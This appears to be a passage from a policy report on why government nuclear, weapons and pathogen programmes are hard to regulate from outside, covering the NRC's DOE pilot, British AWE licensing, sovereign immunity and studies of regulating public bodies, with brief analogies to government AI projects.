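The last row is probably too optimistic, because GAO assumed that every laboratory could cut its safety staff by 28%, the difference between Berkeley and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory handled little radioactive material and had no accelerator. None of the figures include the one-off cost of bringing buildings up to standard. Even so, the highest and lowest figures differ by about $46 million a year for the same two regulators and ten laboratories, so most of the cost of outside regulation depended on how much of its own system DOE was willing to give up.

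### Why DOE withdrew

Bill Richardson became Secretary of Energy in August 1998. That September, DOE wrote to GAO that it was still committed to outside regulation and would propose a law covering some of its research laboratories. In February 1999, Richardson told Congress that DOE would not propose the law. He wrote that the pilot had failed to demonstrate many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties seemed to outweigh them. DOE would spend the money on its other work instead.

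The NRC's staff thought the pilot had shown nearly the opposite. By May 1998 the two agencies had almost agreed on a joint report about Berkeley, including a section on the value the NRC could add. Patricia Rathbun, a member of the NRC's team, told the commissioners that this section had been cut heavily in later drafts and that the team had got one paragraph restored. She would not say that DOE had rewritten the report to support Richardson's decision. McGaffigan accused DOE of "bringing up red herring after red herring" to make the costs look high.

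The NRC gave up on a joint report and sent Congress its own in July 1999. The NRC (1999) said that its existing rules could handle most of the issues at the pilot sites, and that the agency could be the sites' only regulator of radiation safety if Congress gave it the money and staff. It saw benefits in ending DOE's conflict of interest, giving contractors one stable set of rules, and making decisions in a way the public could follow.

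In 2001, Congress again told DOE to plan for the NRC and OSHA to take over regulation of the ten science laboratories. DOE's July 2002 plan proposed more studies before a decision. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, testified that DOE already had enough information. She added that the contractors GAO spoke to, who did most of DOE's science work, all supported outside regulation as long as DOE reduced its own oversight. A House committee called the plan "grossly inadequate", but Congress never passed a law to make the change.

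Nothing protected the pilot from a change of Secretary. DOE had agreed to the trial voluntarily and could end it at any time, and three Secretaries in six years held three different positions on outside regulation. DOE also stood to lose authority, yet it helped to choose the sites, write the reports and decide what happened next.

### The DNFSB's case against licensing weapons work

DOE's strongest ally was the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Congress had asked the Board what its role should be if the weapons sites got an outside regulator, and in November 1998 its five members replied that the sites should not have one.

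The main objection to NRC licensing was delay, because members of the public could demand formal hearings and then appeal to the courts. The Board feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use these rights to hold up new buildings or repairs for years. It cited a proposed uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana, whose application had failed after several years of hearings. It argued that a delay in weapons work could make other countries doubt the American nuclear deterrent.

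The Board also thought the usual penalties made no sense for a government weapons programme, because refusing a licence would stop vital work and fining DOE would take money away from safety. It expected huge costs, citing a DOE staff estimate of $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion. It believed DOE would win the public's trust by working safely, without needing another layer of government.

The Board was defending its own existence, since O'Leary's plan would have merged it into the NRC. But it also knew the weapons sites better than anyone else outside DOE, so its arguments are worth checking against the evidence.

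The pilot provides almost no evidence about delay, because a mock licence involves no hearing and nobody can sue over it. Real cases are more useful. In March 1999 the NRC licensed DOE to store the debris from Three Mile Island's melted core in Idaho. It adopted DOE's environmental study instead of demanding a new one, and settled several issues that DOE was still describing as obstacles at the pilot sites. Private companies also make reactor fuel for the US Navy under NRC licences, so the agency can regulate secret defence work. Still, neither activity would provoke as much opposition as a new plutonium plant, and the Board was right that hearings could be slow. Congress could have limited that risk by changing the procedure, as it had already done when it told the NRC to certify two DOE-owned enrichment plants rather than license them, which was simpler.

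The objection to fines is weaker, because the NRC was willing to license contractors, and a fine on a contractor would come out of the company's earnings, as DOE's own fines do. The Board's point about stopping vital work applies to any regulator that can refuse permission. The pilot could not answer the harder question of how often a regulator would use that power, and for how long.

For evidence on cost, the Board relied partly on those same two enrichment plants, where DOE's data suggested that regulation took up to 16% of the yearly operating budget. But Callan reported in 1998 that the biggest expense in moving the plants to NRC oversight had been making them comply with DOE's existing orders and standards. DOE had required those precautions for years without making sure that its plants took them. This is better evidence of the value of an outside regulator than anything in the pilot,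 because the NRC was actually regulating the plants and they had to comply.

The pilot did little to test whether outside regulation would increase public trust. Managers at Berkeley and Oak Ridge told GAO that an outside regulator would give them more credibility. But only about 50 people came to the public meeting in Oakland on the Berkeley trial, and some of them worked for DOE, the NRC or the laboratories.

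### What a trial with volunteers cannot show

DOE looked for sites with willing contractors and preferred those similar to sites the NRC already regulated. Managers at Berkeley told GAO they had volunteered because they were very confident of passing. None of the three sites had a reactor, a weapons plant or heavy contamination, although defence and clean-up programmes paid for 80% of DOE's nuclear facilities. Jackson, who had visited the Savannah River storage pool, told her staff, "I don't know why it was a pilot." DOE planned to close the pool within a decade.

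Choosing well-run laboratories made regulation look cheap, because they needed few changes, and unnecessary, because inspectors had little to find. Richardson's complaint that the pilot had not demonstrated the benefits was therefore a poor reason to reject outside regulation at the sites with the worst records. The NRC's supporters also could not safely assume that regulation would cost as little at those sites. In 1995 the NRC had estimated that regulating all of DOE would take 1,100 to 1,600 more staff, compared with a fifth of one person at Berkeley. Dicus warned her colleagues in March 1999 that many other DOE facilities were probably below the level of safety the NRC would want, and would be very costly to bring under its rules.

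The simulation also did not test how the agencies would handle conflict, because everyone at the three sites knew that the inspectors could not fine them or shut anything down. The trial apparently showed that the NRC understood DOE's work, but not whether the NRC would dare to issue an order that delayed production, or whether DOE would obey it.

### British weapons sites under licence

Britain makes its nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, two Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) sites in Berkshire. In March 1995 a defence minister told Parliament that the government, the civilian nuclear inspectorate and the contractor that ran AWE had agreed to license both sites during 1997 (Hansard, 1995). The licence took effect on 1 July 1997, a few months before the NRC started its simulation at Berkeley, and put both sites under "the same regulatory regime as civil nuclear sites" (Hansard,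 1997).

Under *The Atomic Weapons Establishment Act 1991 Amendment Order 1997* (1997), licence conditions do not apply to the extent that they affect the design of a nuclear device. The inspectors can therefore regulate the building, the staff, the handling of plutonium and the emergency plans, but they cannot require changes to the warhead's design, which the Ministry of Defence's own regulator oversees. The exemption is narrow because the rest of the site remains under civilian law.

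The inspectorate is now part of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a public body separate from the Ministry of Defence. It has real control over AWE, which needs its agreement for important safety cases. For example, ONR (2022) assessed the safety case for the whole Aldermaston site, and AWE could not put that case into effect without permission. ONR separately assessed a uranium facility that supports the weapons programme, after a review found shortfalls in the facility's safety.

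ONR can also stop work. In May 2022 it banned people from entering part of Aldermaston's plutonium facility until AWE had a safe way of working there. Almost three years later AWE had designed one but was still preparing to use it, according to ONR (2025). In October 2024 ONR ordered AWE to improve safety at a building for explosives, where workers had damaged a component by mishandling it. AWE had complied by the following year, according to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*. ONR can prosecute as well. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million over an electrical accident. Private companies owned AWE then, but the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2021, so a similar fine today would be paid with public money.

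AWE still has shortcomings under licensing. ONR returned Aldermaston to routine attention in March 2025, after a period of closer supervision, because it saw better leadership and decision-making. ONR's *Atomic Weapons Establishment Aldermaston* (2026) records that less than a year later, inspectors examined how the site controls its high-hazard operations and gave an amber rating, meaning they wanted improvements. The public can read about these failures because the ONR (2026) site report for the six months to March is on its website, whereas the DNFSB has stopped posting its own regular reports.

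British officials told GAO in 2002 that outside regulation had made the sites safer and more credible, and that workers felt freer to raise concerns. GAO gave no accident figures to support these claims, and officials tend to speak well of their own reforms. The effect of regulation on delays is also difficult to judge. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, reported in 2020 that a new warhead assembly plant at Burghfield was more than six years late and would cost £1.8 billion, more than twice the original budget. It attributed much of the overspending at Burghfield and on two similar projects to starting construction before the designs were ready. Nuclear safety rules make that mistake more expensive, because the builder may have to redo work to satisfy the regulator.

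The UK government now wants faster regulation. In 2025 it asked the economist John Fingleton to lead a single review of both civil and defence nuclear rules. His opening letter in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* describes the task as promoting better delivery without compromising safety (Fingleton, 2025). His taskforce expected its reforms to make renewing the nuclear deterrent quicker and cheaper, according to World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce*. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that ministers accepted all the recommendations and plan to finish the changes by the end of 2027.

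One of these reforms would extend outside regulation by merging the Ministry of Defence's nuclear safety regulator into ONR. ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) says that ONR is already becoming the default lead regulator on large projects that involve several regulators. The UK government is also giving ONR a legal objective to further government goals for growth, climate and national security. This is a much milder form of the dual mandate that discredited the AEC, because ONR will not build warheads or reactors. But an inspector who wants to halt work at Aldermaston may in future have to explain how that helps national security.

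### Government laboratories for dangerous pathogens

The US Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may keep dangerous germs and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin, has a different structure. Two agencies run it jointly. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture handles threats to animals and crops. Both belong to departments that also own laboratories working with these germs. In 2012 the two agencies agreed that the Agriculture Department would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, so that CDC would no longer inspect itself.

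A serious accident soon tested the arrangement. In June 2014 staff at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta prepared anthrax samples for a new method of identifying bacteria. They thought they had killed the bacteria and sent the samples to other CDC laboratories that had less protection. About a week later someone noticed bacteria growing on a plate that should have been sterile. CDC offered antibiotics and vaccine to the dozens of employees who might have breathed in live anthrax, and none of them fell ill.

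Agriculture Department inspectors spent about two weeks at CDC. They found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in a corridor, expired disinfectant and staff without the right training. CDC had already closed the laboratory, and its director told Congress that the accident was part of a wider pattern. In July, CDC admitted that another of its laboratories had accidentally sent a deadly strain of bird flu to an Agriculture Department laboratory, where researchers had become suspicious when their chickens died.

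CDC would have found it hard to criticize itself as bluntly as the inspectors did, but they arrived after the accident. They had been responsible for CDC's laboratories for more than a year without noticing that one laboratory had no reliable way to check that anthrax was dead. CDC's own inspectors missed a similar problem at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. In 2015 the Army discovered that Dugway had been sending out live anthrax, labelled as dead, for over a decade. The samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories.

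GAO reviewed the programme in 2017 and concluded that it was not fully independent, because both agencies belonged to departments that owned some of the laboratories they regulated. Swapping inspections reduced the conflict of interest, but the agencies had adopted such measures in response to particular complaints and had never formally assessed all the risks of the programme's structure. GAO also found that they had not identified the most dangerous activities, so their inspections might be focusing on the wrong ones. It pointed to Britain, where a separate health and safety agency inspects laboratories that handle pathogens. Both departments accepted GAO's recommendations. In 2025 the same two agencies were still running the programme together.

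GAO's criticism is fair, and agencies that inspect each other face a further problem. Each knows that the other will soon inspect its laboratories, which may tempt both to be lenient. The harsh report on CDC in 2014 suggests that they can resist the temptation, at least when Congress and the press are watching.

The programme can also suspend a laboratory's registration, a power the DNFSB has always lacked. In July 2019 CDC used this power to halt research on dangerous pathogens at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It had found containment failures, including problems with a new system for decontaminating waste water. The Army had to satisfy CDC before restarting the research. Some work resumed that November, and the laboratory was fully open again in March 2020.

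### Power, secrecy, cost and delay compared

| | NRC trial at DOE | Licensing of AWE | Pathogen programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop work | None during the trial | Yes, including in a plutonium facility in 2022 | Yes, including at an Army laboratory in 2019 |
| Security clearance | Hardly tested, since DOE left out its defence facilities | Vetted inspectors work on site, but warhead design is outside the licence | The FBI checks everyone with access to the germs |
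| Cost | At ten laboratories, from $12 million a year more to $34 million a year less | ONR charges AWE for its work | The two agencies pay from their own budgets |
| Delay | Not tested | Projects have run very late, though partly for other reasons | About eight months before Fort Detrick fully reopened |

Security clearance has been a smaller obstacle than DOE's defenders suggested. ONR's inspectors enter buildings where people make warheads. To protect its most sensitive secret, the British government excluded warhead design from their powers. CDC at first withheld details about Fort Detrick from the public on national security grounds, but secrecy did not stop it from closing the laboratory.

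Delay remains the best argument against outside regulation, and the British and Army cases give some idea of how much to expect. Fort Detrick lost several months of biodefence research, which the United States accepted. Britain has kept a nuclear-armed submarine at sea throughout the years that civilian inspectors have licensed its warhead factories. However, the 2022 ban covered only part of one building, and ONR has never had to decide whether to close a whole plant essential to the deterrent.

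## Defence exemptions and the legal immunity of government

Civilian inspectors can close part of Aldermaston's plutonium facility because British licensing law applies there. An outside regulator trying to do the same at an American weapons site would face up to three legal obstacles.

Congress may have exempted military or government work from the safety law. If the law covers the site, sovereign immunity may still stop anyone from suing or fining the agency that runs it, because nobody can sue the government without its consent. If the law is a state law, intergovernmental immunity may stop the state from applying it to federal work at all. An agency can lose one of these protections and keep the others.

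### Reactors for military purposes

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires a licence to build or run a reactor, but Section 110 (in Title 42 of the U.S. Code) exempts facilities that contractors build or run "under contract with and for the account of" the Atomic Energy Commission. DOE inherited this exemption, so companies could start reactors in Idaho in 2026 without an NRC licence. Section 110 also exempts any reactor that the Department of Defense makes or buys with the president's authorisation, even if a contractor runs it.

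Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act (*42 USC 2121*) lets the president authorise reactors "for military purposes", a phrase it leaves undefined. These reactors may not make plutonium or other bomb material except incidentally. The NRC's licensing rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*) repeat the exemption for military reactors and their contractors.

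These exemptions depend on who the reactor is for, regardless of how dangerous it is. A company could build two identical reactors on either side of an army base's fence, one for the Army and one for a utility, and need an NRC licence only for the utility's.

### Lawsuits over accidents

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 is the main law that lets people sue the federal government over accidents. It covers negligence by federal employees but keeps the government's immunity for "discretionary" decisions, meaning those that involve a policy judgement.

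Almost 1,200 people used this law to sue over cancers and deaths they blamed on fallout from bomb tests in Nevada. In 1984 a judge found for ten of the first 24 claimants, partly because the AEC had not properly warned people living downwind. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987, holding that the AEC had been using its discretion when it decided how to run the tests and what to tell the public. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990, almost 40 years after the Nevada tests began.

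Contractors do not automatically share the government's immunity, but they sometimes have similar protection. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that makers of military equipment are protected from lawsuits over design faults if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned the government of any dangers that the maker knew about and the government did not. A company that trained an AI model to a military specification might try the same defence.

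### How DOE's chemical waste came under outside law

Congress has waived more of the federal government's immunity over hazardous waste than over most other dangers. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 requires permits for treating, storing or disposing of such waste. Federal sites must comply like anyone else, though the president may exempt a site if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". But RCRA does not apply to nuclear activities where it would be inconsistent with the Atomic Energy Act, and DOE took this to mean that its nuclear sites were exempt from the whole law.

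The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed, and the Justice Department supported EPA in a legal opinion, *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (February 1984). DOE could be exempt from a particular waste rule if the rule would force it to reveal nuclear secrets, prevent it from doing work that the Atomic Energy Act authorised, or conflict with a need specific to making nuclear material or parts. But DOE had to show the conflict in each case.

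Two environmental groups had already sued DOE over Y-12, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge, and the state of Tennessee had joined them. DOE had admitted in 1983 that the plant had lost about two million pounds of mercury since 1950. The federal district court in eastern Tennessee rejected DOE's main arguments in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984):

| DOE's argument | The court's answer |
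|---|---|
| The Atomic Energy Act keeps states from regulating DOE's nuclear work | DOE did not deny that Y-12 already had to follow state rules under other environmental laws |
| The same Act lets DOE set its own safety standards | DOE may set standards, but its authority is not exclusive |
| Waste permits would expose weapons secrets | DOE had not shown this, and could have asked the president for an exemption |

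The court also found that DOE was discharging pollution without permits, including through more than 200 pipes into one creek. It ordered DOE to apply for the permits but imposed no fine and no injunction, partly because Y-12 was essential to the country's nuclear defence. The plant's military role did not exempt it from the law, but it helped DOE avoid the usual penalties. The case still changed DOE's behaviour. GAO later wrote that DOE and its predecessors had paid little attention to the environmental effects of their work until this lawsuit.

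In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not fine DOE for past violations. Ohio had sued in 1986 over the Fernald plant, which still had no hazardous waste permit ten years after Congress passed RCRA. DOE settled most of the case and agreed on how much it would pay if it lost the rest. It accepted that a court could fine it for disobeying an order.

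Much of the ruling concerned the meaning of "person". Both RCRA and the Clean Water Act let citizens sue any person who breaks the law, and for that purpose they count the United States as a person. The sections on fines also apply to persons, but under a general definition that excludes the United States. Ohio argued that Congress must have meant the wider definition to cover fines as well. The court found this somewhat plausible but rejected it, because other parts of the two laws counted against it and a waiver of immunity has to be unequivocal.

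Ohio also warned that federal sites would not comply without such fines. The court replied that fines for ignoring an order could be just as painful. They can be, but they start only after someone has sued, won an order and seen the agency ignore it. Ohio's worry also had some basis, since *Regulating Government* (Davies and Probst, 2001) found that public bodies were more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act.

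Within six months, Congress reversed half of the ruling by passing the Federal Facility Compliance Act (Public Law 102-386, 1992), which waived the government's immunity from fines under waste law. EPA reads the waiver as covering any violation, single or repeated, from the date of the Act. According to EPA's *Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and Federal Facilities*, federal employees can also face criminal charges individually, but their agencies cannot.

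DOE got special terms for mixed waste, which is both radioactive and chemically hazardous, because it lacked the plants to treat all of it. For three years nobody could fine it for storing this waste. After that it kept its immunity only while it followed a treatment plan approved by an outside regulator, either the state or EPA. Otherwise it risked fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, or about $9 million a year. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (1994) found DOE still months away from draft plans, with the deadline in October 1995.

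States have since used their power to fine. After a waste drum burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in 2014, New Mexico proposed $54 million in fines against DOE and its contractors. DOE settled by paying for about $73 million of projects in the state, including repairs to roads that its waste trucks use.

The 1992 Act did not amend the Clean Water Act, so states still cannot fine DOE for past water pollution. It also left purely radioactive waste outside RCRA, and so largely under DOE's own control. When Congress created NNSA in 1999, state attorneys general worried that the wording of the new law might undo part of the 1992 waiver.

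### State law and federal contractors

The Supreme Court ruled in 1819 that states may not interfere with the federal government's operations. *At a Vestige of the Manhattan Project, a Fight over Workers' Compensation* (Duff, 2022) explains that states generally cannot tax or regulate federal property or work unless Congress lets them. This rule prevents a single state from blocking a project that the rest of the country needs.

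Private companies do most of the clean-up at DOE's Hanford site in Washington State. In 2018 the state passed a law that made it easier for people doing federal work there to win compensation for illness, which raised the federal government's costs. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *United States v. Washington* (2022). A state may not regulate the federal government directly or single out federal contractors for worse treatment than other employers.

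Washington State had relied on a 1936 law in which Congress let states apply their workers' compensation laws to federal land "in the same way and to the same extent" as elsewhere. The court thought this could reasonably be read to cover only general laws that apply to every employer. Because a waiver of federal immunity must be clear, a reasonable narrow reading prevails over a broader one. The state had already replaced its law with one that was not limited to federal work.

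A state law is more likely to apply to federal sites if it is general. In 1988 the court let Ohio order extra compensation for a worker injured by a safety violation at a DOE uranium plant. Ohio's rule covered all employers, so it fell within the 1936 waiver. But the same ruling confirmed that a state cannot directly regulate a federally owned site without a clear waiver, even if a private company runs it. Most DOE laboratories are federally owned and run by private contractors.

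To regulate a federal laboratory, a state therefore needs a law that treats everyone alike and an Act of Congress that clearly lets the state enforce that law against the laboratory. Congress will usually not have passed such an Act yet for a new technology, so federal work on it starts out immune from state regulation.

### The Navy's reactors

An exempt programme can still be very safe. At the end of 2025 the US Navy had 81 nuclear-powered ships and three moored training ships. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that nobody in the programme has received more than 2 rem of radiation in a year since 1979. The Navy adopted today's legal limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, seven years before the AEC did and 27 years before the NRC made it binding on civilian plants. *Environmental Monitoring and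 Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2026) adds that no member of the public has received measurable exposure.

These are the programme's own figures, because it regulates itself. Outside reviewers have broadly supported them. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991) found no evidence of unsafe radiological operations at the Navy's research sites, and in 1983 a federal health institute judged one shipyard's radiation records reliable. However, GAO also noted minor incidents at the research sites and old pollution that needed constant monitoring. Both reviews are more than 30 years old.

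The programme also decides which radiation injury claims to count. Since 2023 it has omitted new awards by the Department of Veterans Affairs from its table of claims, because the Navy considers them unjustified. There were 128 such awards in 2025 alone, a number Mueller and colleagues disclose in a footnote. The Navy may well be right, since the doses were low, but it has an obvious interest in finding the awards unjustified.

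Admirers usually credit the programme's structure. Admiral Hyman Rickover built the programme and ran it for more than 30 years. When he left, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 to preserve the way it worked. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) puts one director in charge of both the Navy and DOE halves of the programme for an eight-year term. The director supervises the reactors from research to disposal, sets and enforces the safety rules, helps choose the people who run the reactors, and has direct access to both Secretaries. The U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps the order in force until Congress changes the law, so a president cannot withdraw it alone.

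The long term of the director of Naval Reactors would be easy to copy. A director normally stays long enough to live with the results of a decision, whereas three Secretaries of Energy took three different positions on outside regulation in the 1990s. But the term doesn't guarantee continuity, because the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can agree to end it early. One director left in 2015, after less than three years, to become Chief of Naval Operations.

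Congress could also give the head of an AI project the same technical authority, but this would be riskier. The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both delivering reactors and judging their safety, which is close to the dual mandate that discredited the AEC. This arrangement probably works better in the Navy because sailors live beside the reactors, and a serious accident could close foreign ports to the fleet. The programme also has internal checks. A DOE representative at each shipyard reports to the director instead of the yard's managers, and radiation technicians must stop any work that could lead to a mistake.

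The Navy's reliance on one technology is the hardest feature to copy. Almost all its reactors since the 1950s have used pressurised water, so its engineers can learn from decades of experience with similar machines. AI developers change their methods within months, and they have no measure of harm as simple as a radiation dose.

NASA was already comparing its methods with the Navy's when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, and it promised in its *NNBE Progress Report* (2003) to keep looking for best practices. The board that investigated the accident cited Naval Reactors as a model and urged NASA to create a technical authority independent of the shuttle's budget and schedule. NASA created one but reorganised it within a few years. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover had warned Congress against looking for one simple trick behind the programme's success,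 because each part depended on the others.

### The Army's fatal accident

The Army's reactor programme was also exempt from licensing, and its SL-1 reactor had the only reactor accident in the United States known to have killed people immediately. SL-1 was a small prototype in Idaho for a reactor that would power remote Arctic radar stations. The AEC owned it, a contractor managed it and military crews operated it.

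On the night of 3 January 1961, two soldiers and a sailor were reconnecting the control rods, which hold back the chain reaction, after maintenance. The job required lifting the central rod about four inches, but one of them pulled it out about 20 inches, for reasons nobody has established. In a few thousandths of a second the reactor, designed for 3 megawatts of heat, reached nearly 20,000. Water in the core flashed to steam and threw the reactor vessel about nine feet into the air, and all three men died.

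The accident was possible because the design allowed a runaway reaction to start when that one rod was pulled out. Earlier warning signs included rods that had been sticking for weeks and strips of the material that helped keep the reactor shut down falling off inside the core. The crew was allowed to do this dangerous job by hand, at night, with no engineer present. After the accident, designers made it a basic rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful rod fully withdrawn.

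Both programmes were exempt from outside licensing, so the exemption alone cannot explain why their records differ. The Army had less money, only eight reactors of several different types, and no long-serving leader with Rickover's power. But an outside reviewer would have had good reason to question a reactor that one person could set off by hand. Without outside review, the crew's safety depended on how well the Army checked its own work. The Army gave up its reactors in the 1970s, largely because they cost too much.

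### Secrecy, speed and command

Supporters of defence exemptions argue that outsiders could leak secrets, that licensing takes too long in an emergency, and that commanders must be free to take risks in war. Each argument justifies an exemption, but usually a narrower one than the Atomic Energy Act provides.

Governments can regulate secret facilities by giving inspectors security clearances, as Britain does at its warhead factories. DOE's claim in the Y-12 case failed because the department offered no evidence that waste permits would reveal anything secret. According to GAO, DOE's advisory committee found in 1995 that the department had used secrecy to avoid public scrutiny.

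The need for speed is a reason for temporary exemptions. A presidential exemption under RCRA lasts for at most a year, though the president can renew it and must report it to Congress. In 1995 President Clinton granted one to the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. Former workers had sued, claiming that burning waste there had made them ill. The exemption covered only rules that would have required disclosing classified information, but the workers still lost their main case because the evidence was secret. Even a narrow exemption can leave people without a remedy, though in this case the public at least knew that the president had granted it and when it would expire.

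The argument about command is stronger on the battlefield than at a laboratory or training site. Even at sea, the Navy requires crews to follow reactor procedures that Naval Reactors has approved, and the director of Naval Reactors has a say in who may operate the reactor, so reactor safety is not left to the ship's captain. If a warship can work under rules from outside its normal chain of command, a research site at home probably can too.

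### How an exemption spreads

An exemption for military purposes is easiest to apply when military and civilian work are clearly separate. The Army's return to nuclear power is making that separation less clear. Under Project Janus, the military plans to put small reactors on its bases, and it was considering nine sites in April 2026. A presidential order of May 2025 calls for the first reactor to be running by 30 September 2028. Orrick describes the project as a way to commercialise the technology, and thinks the military may have authority to sell limited amounts of electricity off base.

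The NRC does not license a reactor that the president authorises for military purposes, even if a private company runs it and it does much the same job as a civilian reactor, such as heating barracks and powering offices. Under a rule that the NRC proposed in April 2026 and finalised that October, the company can cite the military's approval as evidence when it asks the NRC to license the same design for civilian customers, provided the reactor has been tested and shown to work safely. A decision made under a defence exemption can therefore affect the safety of civilian reactors.

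A general-purpose AI model would be even harder to classify, because it can help one user design a battery and another attack an enemy's computer network. If a safety law exempted any model with a military use, a government could exempt almost any model it trained by giving the armed forces access to it. The May 2025 order also told DOE to begin designating AI data centres at its sites as critical defence facilities, where appropriate. The designation does not exempt a training run from any safety law, but lawyers could cite it as evidence that the run served a military purpose.

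## Why regulators are weaker against public bodies, and what the data show

Even if Congress closed the gaps in the law, so that a safety regulator could inspect, fine and halt a government AI project as it could a company, the regulator might not use those powers and the project's managers might not take them seriously. Since the 1970s, some political scientists have argued that both problems tend to be worse when the government owns the regulated body. Researchers have tested this on thousands of power plants, hospitals, sewage works and water utilities, with mixed results.

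### Wilson and Rachal's argument

In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, and Patricia Rachal examined cases where a government can reach its goal only if one of its agencies changes how another behaves. They thought such cases were becoming common. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) groups their reasons for pessimism into four categories.

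- **Money.** The government can threaten to withhold public health insurance payments from a private hospital. A veterans' hospital gets its budget separately, so a health regulator has no such threat to make. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that generates electricity, lived on its own earnings and bonds.
- **Competing goals.** TVA had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap power to poor Americans. The Boston Housing Authority broke housing codes and pointed to the need to keep rents low.
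- **Control.** A federal office that tried to improve other agencies' hiring had no say over their budgets, staff or structure. With a company, the government could have ended a contract or gone to court.
- **Independence.** An agency under pressure can find allies elsewhere in government, and Wilson and Rachal thought the separation of powers kept courts out of disputes between agencies.

"Can the Government Regulate Itself?", a 1977 paper by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," so people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day operations in private hands. Applied to AI, this would mean that a government that wants frontier models to be strongly regulated should avoid building them itself.

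In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court stopped TVA from finishing the Tellico Dam because the dam threatened an endangered fish. The next year Congress exempted the dam from the law, and TVA completed it.

But Wilson and Rachal's examples were all public bodies, and Koppell objected that they had not shown private firms to be easier to regulate. Cutting off a hospital's funds is such a blunt threat that regulators rarely use it, and large companies are good at lobbying. Koppell compared eight published case studies of regulating public bodies with eight of regulating private ones and found no dramatic difference. Courts were active in four of the public cases and two of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal would have predicted. He warned that the sample was too small to settle the question.

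For *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985), Wilson and Richardson interviewed managers and officials at three public and three private electric utilities, paired by state. Politicians and campaigners were pressing all six to save energy, and the private utilities had done much more. A city official in Los Angeles called the municipal utility there "more private than the privates". In Florida, Tampa Electric had 50 people working on conservation, about 1.6% of its staff, while the city-owned utility in Jacksonville had 12, or 0.8%.

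Wilson and Richardson concluded, surprisingly, that public ownership protects managers from political demands, even though politicians own the utility on the public's behalf. But the private and municipal utilities also had different overseers. State commissions with professional staff regulated the private utilities, and often approved higher prices only if the company saved energy. The municipal utilities answered to city councils or part-time boards with almost no staff, and paid part of their revenue into the city treasury. One Los Angeles manager said of the utility's overseers, "we educate the board". The study may therefore be better evidence for professional outside regulators than against public ownership.

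### When it pays to comply, and to punish

In 2015 Konisky and Teodoro, in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, turned the argument into a model of two decisions. A company or agency complies with a rule if:

cost of complying < expected cost of violating

A regulator punishes a violation if:

cost of tolerating it > cost of penalising it

They describe what goes into each side in words. One simple way to write it in symbols is:

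C + B < P × (1 − A) × F + R

T > K + A × T

In the first line, C is the price of the equipment or work that the rule requires, and B is the difficulty of getting the money for it. P is the chance of a penalty, A is the chance of escaping it on appeal, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the loss of customers, investors and reputation. In the second line, T is the harm from leaving the violation unpunished, and K is what it costs the regulator to impose the penalty. If the violator wins its appeal, the regulator still bears K and the violation goes unpunished.

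Konisky and Teodoro assume that C, F and T are the same for public and private bodies, but they expect the other terms to differ for political reasons.

**Budgets raise B.** A company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, at least if its competitors have to buy one too. The manager of a public plant has to persuade elected officials to raise charges or taxes, or to cut other spending.

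**Closure is unlikely, which lowers R.** A regulator can threaten to close a company that keeps breaking the rules, and the company may also lose business. Konisky and Teodoro point out that EPA could hardly threaten to put the US Navy out of business. A public water utility's customers usually have no other supplier.

A public body's political allies can weaken its regulator. In 1999 Ted Stevens, a senator from Alaska, was angry about an EPA penalty against an Army base in his state. Davies and Probst recount that he added a clause to a spending bill that stopped the Defense Department from paying any environmental penalty without specific approval from Congress. President Clinton was unhappy with the clause, but the government needed the rest of the bill.

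Fellow feeling makes regulators more reluctant to penalize other public agencies. Some federal officials whom Davies and Probst interviewed said "we" when talking about another agency. A regulator may also depend on the agency it would be punishing, and the law limits fines on federal bodies, which makes penalties harder to impose.

The numbers below are invented to show how the terms combine. A company and a public agency each need the same $10 million piece of equipment.

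| | Company | Public agency |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment (C) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Trouble of getting the money (B) | $1 million | $4 million |
| Chance of a fine (P) | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of escaping it on appeal (A) | 10% | 40% |
| Fine (F) | $16 million | $16 million |
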